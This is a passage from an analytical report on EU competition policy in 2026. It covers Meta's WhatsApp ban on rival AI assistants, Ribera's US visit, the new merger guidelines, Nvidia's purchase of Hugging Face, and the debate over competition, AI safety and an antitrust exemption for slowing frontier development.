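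In February, Ribera argued that AI markets were developing too fast for the Commission to wait, and that Meta's policy might do irreparable harm in the meantime. In Washington in March, she called interim measures well suited to fast-moving digital markets (Hirst and Crofts, 2026, *Ribera defends EU DMA against bias, user experience criticism*). To impose such measures, the Commission has to show both an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. It had imposed them only once since the current rules took effect in 2004, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

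Meta disputed that WhatsApp was an important route to users. It said people could find AI assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices, and that it had not designed its business tools for the volume of messages chatbots generate. ChatGPT's success supports Meta on the first point, since most of its users never needed WhatsApp. The argument is less convincing for smaller developers such as Luzia, a Spanish company that built much of its assistant's following on WhatsApp and was among those that complained to the Italian authority. The volume of messages might justify limits or a charge, but it does not readily explain a complete ban on one type of company.

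Early in March, Meta offered to readmit competing assistants in Europe for twelve months in return for a fee. This made the dispute partly about price, because a high enough fee per message would keep out a service that most people use for free. The Commission imposed interim measures on 9 June to preserve "free access to WhatsApp for rival AI", according to the title of Ribera's press remarks in the European Commission's *Speeches by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera*.

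The order is provisional, and the Commission still has to decide whether Meta broke the law. If it clears Meta, the company will have carried its competitors' traffic for a time without good reason. The best argument for Ribera's haste is that waiting could have done more lasting harm, because a fine would not bring back companies that had failed in the meantime. That argument depends on WhatsApp being as important to small developers as the Commission believes.

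### The visit to the United States

Ribera travelled to the United States in late March with the cases still open. PYMNTS lists meetings in San Francisco on 24 March with Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and one the next day with Andy Jassy of Amazon. These were to be her first meetings with Pichai, Zuckerberg and Altman. OpenAI had lost its place on WhatsApp because of Meta's ban, so it stood to gain from the case that Meta was fighting.

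Hirst and Crofts (2026) report in *EU antitrust chief uses US visit to warn against power politics* that Ribera told the heads of Google, Amazon and Meta that the EU's rules for the largest platforms were not negotiable. They do not say what, if anything, she discussed with Altman.

A few days before Ribera arrived, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, criticised the DMA at a conference in Budapest. He accused the EU of "hostility toward American firms" and of wrongly assuming that large companies are bad. He argued that misapplied competition law could leave everyone worse off. He also wanted American businesses to put their country's interests and culture first. His view of business was more openly national than Ribera's. The two did not meet during her trip. US officials had already threatened to retaliate if the Commission penalised American technology companies.

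Ribera replied on 27 March at the American Bar Association's antitrust conference in Washington. She said the DMA had nothing to do with trade or politics and was meant to make companies comply, not to fine them. She said small companies were already benefiting from it, partly because it made data available for training AI. She also warned of "political intrusion" in competition enforcement. *EU's Ribera warns against 'political intrusion' in competition policy* (Crofts and Hirst, 2026) reports that she wanted authorities to make a technical assessment, though one "not isolated from reality". In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, she said the EU would "stand firm" if anyone challenged its right to regulate.

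At the time, five of the seven gatekeepers were American. The other two were ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking, which is based in Amsterdam. The numerical thresholds apply whatever a company's nationality, and American companies run most of the largest platforms in Europe, so the list does not settle the argument over hostility to American companies. The fines the Commission imposed on Apple and Meta under the DMA in 2025 do not show much hostility either. They were in the hundreds of millions of euros, far less than some of its earlier penalties against American technology companies.

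Ferguson's side has a better example in the cloud designations, since the Commission named two American services that did not meet the thresholds. The Commission can answer that they are the two largest in the EU, but it had to use its judgment to designate them, and a government that already suspects bias will be less willing to trust that judgment.

Benoît Cœuré, the head of France's competition authority, made a different criticism at the same conference. He said he knew nobody in Europe who could explain how the DMA and the EU's other digital laws fit together, and he warned against adding more rules. His objection was directly relevant to Ribera, who was considering changes to the DMA as part of a review that year.

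### Power, democracy and sovereignty

In Washington, Ribera had spoken of a "worrying trend" towards more power in fewer companies. She developed the point at the European Competition Forum in Brussels on 17 June, a week after the order against Meta. According to MLex (2026), she argued that economic, technological and informational power were gathering "in the very same few hands" and that AI was accelerating this.

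The three kinds of power can reinforce one another. A company can spend its profits on a leading model and then use its own search engine or messaging app to influence what people read. The Google case has all these elements, because the same company finds the news, summarises it and decides how prominently the original article appears.

This is why Ribera would not treat the problem as "merely a competition question". She asked whether democratic societies were comfortable depending on a few private companies for technology that affects access to information and public debate. Price is a poor measure of this dependence because many AI assistants are free, and a free service can still leave a country with few independent sources of news.

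The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, quoted in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), make a more conventional case for intervention. They argue that market power in AI both raises the price of AI and lowers the wages of the workers AI displaces. Their case does not depend on any view about democracy.

Ribera's argument leaves the Commission's legal tests unchanged. To act against Google or Meta, the Commission still has to prove an abuse of dominance, and it cannot prohibit a merger simply because the buyer has too much political influence. She had recognised a similar limit in Berlin, where she said that parliaments decide political priorities and competition enforcement can only complement them, according to an extract published by the Commission. Concern for democracy can help explain which cases she puts first, but the companies can still win those cases on ordinary competition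 grounds.

Her argument about sovereignty is further removed from competition law. Agence Europe's *Teresa Ribera says EU must build its own European public digital infrastructure* reports a speech in May in which she said that Europe depended on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure, and that American companies held over 70 per cent of its cloud market.

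In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Mythos, then its most advanced model, because of national security concerns about its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Ribera said at the forum that such restrictions showed how quickly technological dependence could become a strategic vulnerability. In her view, Europe could not remain secure if others controlled critical technologies.

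The example supports building AI in Europe more than antitrust enforcement. A government, not a dominant company, cut off access to Mythos, and it could have given the same order to ten competing American developers, so more competition among them would not have protected European users. Digital Watch's *Weekly #265 ‘Tech Liberation Day’* (2026) describes a more direct response that the Commission had published earlier that month, a package of measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software.

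Ribera saw enforcement as a complement to such measures. It would keep markets open to new companies, so that "yesterday's market power does not determine tomorrow's technological winners". A European developer with a good model still needs computing power and a way to reach customers, which the cloud and WhatsApp cases concern. But enforcement cannot supply money or engineers, and an open market may equally favour another American company, such as OpenAI, which would be among the first to benefit from access to WhatsApp.

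In Washington Ribera had insisted that the DMA had no political purpose, yet by June she was linking digital regulation to Europe's independence from foreign technology. The two positions are compatible if the Commission applies the same rules to every company and sovereignty is only one reason for having them. Even so, holding both makes it easier for Ferguson to argue that the EU objects to companies partly because they are American-owned.

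### Larger European companies

Europe's dependence on foreign technology has led many politicians to call for larger European companies, which often means allowing more mergers. Ribera accepted part of this argument in the same June speech, saying that Europe had enough ideas and talent but lacked scale. ION Analytics' *European bank tie-ups ‘urgently needed’ as EC acknowledges scale imperative* reports that she wanted cross-border mergers between large banks and thought member states should applaud them.

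Ribera could support cross-border bank mergers without relaxing the competition test, although such support seems to conflict with her warnings about power in a few hands. Two banks from different countries may have few customers in common, so their merger can create a larger company without leaving people in either country with much less choice. The obstacle is often a national government, as when Germany opposed the Italian bank UniCredit's pursuit of Commerzbank.

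A merger between two cloud companies or AI developers that compete for the same European customers would be harder to judge. It might give them the money to challenge Amazon or OpenAI, but it would also remove a choice for customers who want a European supplier. The merged company might not keep a promise to invest the savings in research. Merger law applies the same test whatever the companies' nationality, so American companies could also use an argument about scale that helped two European ones.

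Ribera answered in June that the Commission needed better analysis, not weaker control. She said Europe could not call for companies able to compete worldwide and then refuse to ask whether its merger rules reflected global competition and the need for investment. She promised a "more holistic" assessment but, as in 2025, ruled out a "blank cheque". She took the same position in a July interview with Agenda Pública (2026), saying she wanted European companies to be able to grow and large technology companies to obey EU rules.

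The position is consistent in principle, because a company can be large and still face competition. A large European cloud company could increase competition if customers could easily leave it, while a much smaller company could reduce competition by controlling something that others cannot replace. It is harder to decide how much weight to give a merger's promised investment against a more immediate loss of choice. Her remarks about a holistic assessment gave companies no way to predict how the two would be weighed, so the new merger guidelines had to provide one.

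## September to December 2026: Nvidia and Hugging Face, new merger guidelines and AI risk

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open AI models. The price was about eighteen times what Nvidia reportedly paid for Run:ai. Both deals raise the concern that the leading maker of AI chips could use software to steer customers towards its own hardware, but Hugging Face has a much stronger position in its market than Run:ai had.

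### What Nvidia is buying

Developers publish models, training data and small demonstration programs on Hugging Face's site, where other people can download or try them. The company also maintains Transformers, a free software library that gives programmers a common way to load and run many models. It earns money from business accounts and from renting out computers on which customers run models.

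A model can usually run on several makes of chip, but someone has to write and test the code that makes it run well on each. Hugging Face does part of this work with chip makers, including Nvidia's competitors. Tech.eu's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report* (2026) notes that Nvidia invested in the company in a 2023 funding round. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in the same round, so no single chip maker has owned the company until now.

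According to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep Hugging Face open to all models, clouds, computing platforms and frameworks (the toolkits developers use to build models). But Nvidia could keep that promise and still favour its own chips. If Hugging Face's engineers tuned new models for Nvidia's chips first, AMD's customers could download the models but might find that they ran slowly on AMD hardware for the first few months. Nvidia could also make its own chips the default for customers who rent computers through the site. And a competitor that wanted Hugging Face to support a new chip from launch would have to share technical details with a company that Nvidia owned.

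Ten civil society groups have opposed the purchase in a letter. The case against it is stronger than the case against the Run:ai deal, which the Commission approved because Run:ai had no significant position and customers could get similar software elsewhere. Many developers look first on Hugging Face for an open model. Developers publish there because the users are there, and a new site would struggle to attract either group without the other.

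On the other hand, anyone can copy an open model and host it elsewhere, as far as its licence allows. The Commission relied on a similar point when it approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 2018. It found that Microsoft would make GitHub less valuable by closing it to competing tools, because developers were able and willing to leave. Nvidia has the same reason for restraint, but it has more to gain from favouring its own products. It takes in more than $200 billion a year, mostly from chips, so it could afford to lose all of Hugging Face's revenue to protect a small share of its chip sales. The more likely danger would be slightly worse support for other chips, because developers might not leave over it.

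The case for the deal is that Nvidia would support open models, which matter a great deal to Europe. A European company that cannot afford to build its own foundation model can adapt an open one and run it on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. Nvidia has the money to keep Hugging Face's free site running and the chips to train more open models. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because open models create many customers for its chips besides the few large companies that are now designing their own chips.

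The title of Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) raises the possibility that the deal could make Europe less dependent on foreign AI. Hugging Face has French founders, but its head office is in New York, so the purchase would move it from one American owner to another. Europe would become less dependent only if the deal led to more or better open models, which European companies could use regardless of who owned the site.

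The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

### How the deal could reach the Commission

Stanciuc puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. That is too little to meet the main set of EU thresholds, which would require Hugging Face to have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. The alternative set would require more than €100 million there. A euro is worth more than a dollar, so well over two-thirds of Hugging Face's sales would have to come from the EU, which is unlikely for a company with customers all over the world. Nvidia would therefore normally not have to notify the Commission of the purchase, which is worth nearly $13 billion. It does not have to report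 the deal under the DMA either, because it is not a gatekeeper.

The Commission could still review the deal after an Article 22 referral. Italy, which referred Run:ai, could use its call-in power again if it saw a concrete risk to competition in Italy. Nvidia's worldwide turnover is well above the €5 billion threshold in the Italian rules, and Italy can act until six months after a purchase is complete. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) says the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, so the Italian authority would have until the second half of that year. However, Nvidia is challenging this kind of referral in the Run:ai case, and the General Court could rule against such referrals while the new deal is still open.

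Germany might offer a safer route to a referral. Its competition authority can review a purchase worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany, even if its sales there are small. Hugging Face, which German companies and research groups use, is more likely to meet that condition than Inflection was. If the rule applied, Germany would have jurisdiction under one of its ordinary thresholds, so Nvidia's objection to discretionary call-ins would not affect the referral.

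Nvidia could also ask for an EU review itself, if at least three member states could review the deal under their own laws. Facebook did this in 2014 when it bought WhatsApp, because one review in Brussels was simpler than several national ones.

Ribera cannot start a merger review on her own by any of these routes. The Commission can invite a state to refer the deal, as it did with Grail, but the state must agree. In her reported speeches over the following weeks, Ribera talked about the largest technology companies as a group.

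### The new merger guidelines

The Commission published a draft of its new merger guidelines on 30 April 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026) reports that Ribera said when announcing the draft the day before, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it." She described a passionate debate inside the Commission about how to preserve the single market while encouraging innovation.

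On 7 September the Commission and the OECD held a joint event on merger control. It covered scale, market power and the benefits of mergers in fast-changing markets, according to the OECD's *Replay of the event Modernising merger control for an evolving world*.

The Commission announced on 7 December that it had adopted the guidelines. They apply to mergers that companies notify after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The new guidelines replace both the 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and the 2008 guidelines on other mergers, such as a chip maker's purchase of a software company.

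The press disagreed about whether the Commission had become more lenient. El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) presented the reform as a relaxation that would help create European champions. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) emphasised stricter scrutiny. Both readings have some basis. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) lists among the April draft's aims both tighter rules for purchases by dominant companies and a greater readiness to take a merger's benefits into account.

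The guidelines explain when a merger that makes companies larger can increase competition, and how officials will distinguish it from one that creates harmful market power. For example, two small cloud companies could together bid for contracts that now go only to Amazon or Microsoft. The Commission also recognises that companies compete on resilience. Customers may value a supplier that can keep delivering through a crisis, so a merger that removed a reliable alternative could do harm even if prices stayed the same.

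The section on innovation includes the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*, the draft covered mergers that might lead a company to drop or delay one of two overlapping research projects, and mergers that might slow innovation across a whole industry. The second kind of harm is harder to prove, because officials have to estimate how fast the industry would have innovated without the merger.

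The guidelines also contain the "innovation shield" that Ribera had described in 2025 without saying whether it would depend on the size of the startup or the power of the buyer. The draft made the buyer's position count. It protected mergers in several situations, including these:

- One company's research project overlaps with a market where the other already sells, their combined share is no more than 40 per cent, and at least three independent competitors have comparable projects.
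- Two research projects overlap, and at least three independent innovators remain.
- The companies have overlapping abilities to innovate, with a combined share of no more than 25 per cent in that field.
- A company buys a startup, and the buyer is neither the largest company in the relevant market nor a gatekeeper under the DMA.

The last condition would exclude Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It is less clear how it would apply to Nvidia, which is the largest company in AI chips but not in sharing open models. If "the relevant market" meant only the startup's own market, a dominant supplier from another layer of the AI stack could benefit from the shield. The condition would protect competition better if it covered every market the merger might affect.

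The Commission is now more willing to consider benefits that take time to appear, such as a product that depends on years of research. Under the 2004 guidelines, companies already had to show that the benefits would reach customers, that they depended on the merger and that officials could verify them. Later benefits are harder to verify. Ribera had promised in April that the Commission would not approve mergers based on companies' "wishful thinking", according to The Capitol Forum's *Ribera* (2026). AI companies may find that standard especially hard to meet, since few can predict what their models will do in five years.

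Von der Leyen said the reform would help European companies become "global champions", while Ribera, according to El Español, warned companies not to read it as a "blank cheque" for creating oligopolies or monopolies. The practical change may be smaller than either of them implied, because the Commission had approved more than 99 per cent of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times. In *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*, Reed Smith expected the Commission to assess most mergers much as before, since the legal test had not changed.

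The guidelines do not expand the range of mergers the Commission can review, so they do not give it the power to review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. But if a state referred the purchase to the Commission and Nvidia notified it in 2027, officials would assess it under the new guidelines. They could consider more fully how Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face might affect innovation by other chip makers, and Nvidia could argue that its investment in open models would bring long-term benefits.

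### Competition and AI risk

On 12 September, the leaders of three of the largest AI companies seemed to agree that it was time to slow frontier AI development. The American legal scholar John Palfrey welcomed this but doubted that anything would change, because the companies had a long record of "mostly just charging ahead" (Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*).

Two days later in Madrid, Ribera called the AI companies' warnings "absolutely worrying" and argued for regulation, according to *Teresa Ribera considera “absolutamente preocupantes” los avisos de los gigantes* (Vélez, 2026). She also thought a debate about regulating data centres was a good idea.

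RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) describes how Ribera connected AI risk with economic power. She wanted governments to agree on safe and transparent AI regulation based on competitive markets. She wanted the rules to prevent power from concentrating in a few hands and to hold those who develop and run AI systems responsible for them. She said it was very hard to find another time in history when anyone had held as much economic power as the digital giants. She also said society as a whole should benefit from AI, partly because considerable public effort had gone into creating it.

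Someone in the audience asked whether the EU should change its technology rules to avoid conflict with the United States. Ribera favoured dialogue, but said this did not mean giving way for another country's convenience.

Ribera argued for advance rules on 17 September at Fordham University's annual competition conference in New York. In an extract published by the European Commission, she said that antitrust enforcement had long been the "first line of defence" but could come too late in digital markets, which was why the EU had the DMA. She said a main aim of her enforcement had been to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI".

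The WhatsApp case shows what she meant by late. Almost five months passed between Meta's full ban on competing AI assistants and the Commission's interim measures. If a rule had already required Meta to admit them, the Commission would not have had to show dominance and urgent harm first. But legislators have to predict which conduct will be harmful, and they can write a rule so broad that it forbids something useful or so narrow that it misses the next problem.

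The DMA is also not a safety law. It can require a company to open its platform to a competitor's assistant, but not to test that assistant for dangerous abilities. Safety falls mainly under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

Ribera reportedly also believes that competition in AI itself reduces risk. This is easiest to defend for harms that customers notice. A hospital that finds one company's model unreliable can switch to another if a competitor offers one, and the threat of losing customers gives the company a reason to fix the fault. Having several suppliers also makes a country less exposed to a failure or bad decision at any one of them, and a company with real competitors may find it harder to dictate terms to its regulators.

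The opposing argument is that competition drives AI companies to cut corners on safety. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers and investors to one that does not, so each has a reason to test less than it would like. The argument is strongest for harms that fall on outsiders. If a model helps a criminal attack a power station, most of the victims are not the developer's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying from someone else. A more competitive market would not correct this, and might make it worse by reducing the profits that fund safety work.

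The effect of competition on AI safety therefore depends on which risk is at issue and where competition increases. Access to WhatsApp lets more companies offer assistants, but many of these use existing models, so it need not speed up the race to build more powerful ones. Cheaper chips and easier access to computing power probably would, because more companies could join that race. Safety rules that bind every developer would reduce the conflict between competition and safety, because no company could gain customers by skipping the required tests. This makes Ribera's combination of competitive markets and regulation easier to defend than competition alone.

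### The request for an antitrust exemption

AI companies have proposed a different solution, an exemption from antitrust law that would let them slow development together. This follows from the argument about cutting corners. If no company dares to slow down alone, an agreement would allow all of them to slow down without losing ground to one another.

Such an agreement would face a serious obstacle in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". In 2021, under Vestager, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the car makers, which had held back a technology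 that would have reduced harm, the AI companies could say that they were holding one back for safety.

Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements if they contribute to technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. A common set of safety tests before release might qualify, because the companies could still compete on price and quality. A limit on how much computing power each company may use would be much harder to justify, because it would restrict development directly and could protect the leading companies from smaller ones that were catching up.

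The best argument for an exemption is that companies could begin to slow down before governments had agreed on a law. But the companies would decide for themselves how much to slow down and when to stop, and they would have to exchange information that could help them coordinate on prices. A legal limit would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey a law do not need an exemption from competition rules, and elected governments would answer for the limit. A legal limit would also fit Ribera's preference for rules set in advance and her remark in Berlin that parliaments decide political priorities.

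In Lisbon on 9 November, Ribera extended her argument about corporate power to security, speaking of large technology companies in general. Slashdot's *Europe Must Rethink Security As Big Tech Power Grows, EU Says* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which she said that testing and monitoring the devices connected to critical infrastructure was no longer enough. She said security also meant ensuring that "democratic and transparent patterns" governed the companies themselves, and she wanted Europe to act quickly.

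This goes further than her case for competition. More suppliers would make it easier for a government to replace one it did not trust, but would not make any of them more democratic. Antitrust law and the DMA restrict what companies do in the market but give the Commission no general power over how they govern themselves. The EU would need new legislation to impose such a requirement, or governments would have to write it into their contracts with suppliers.
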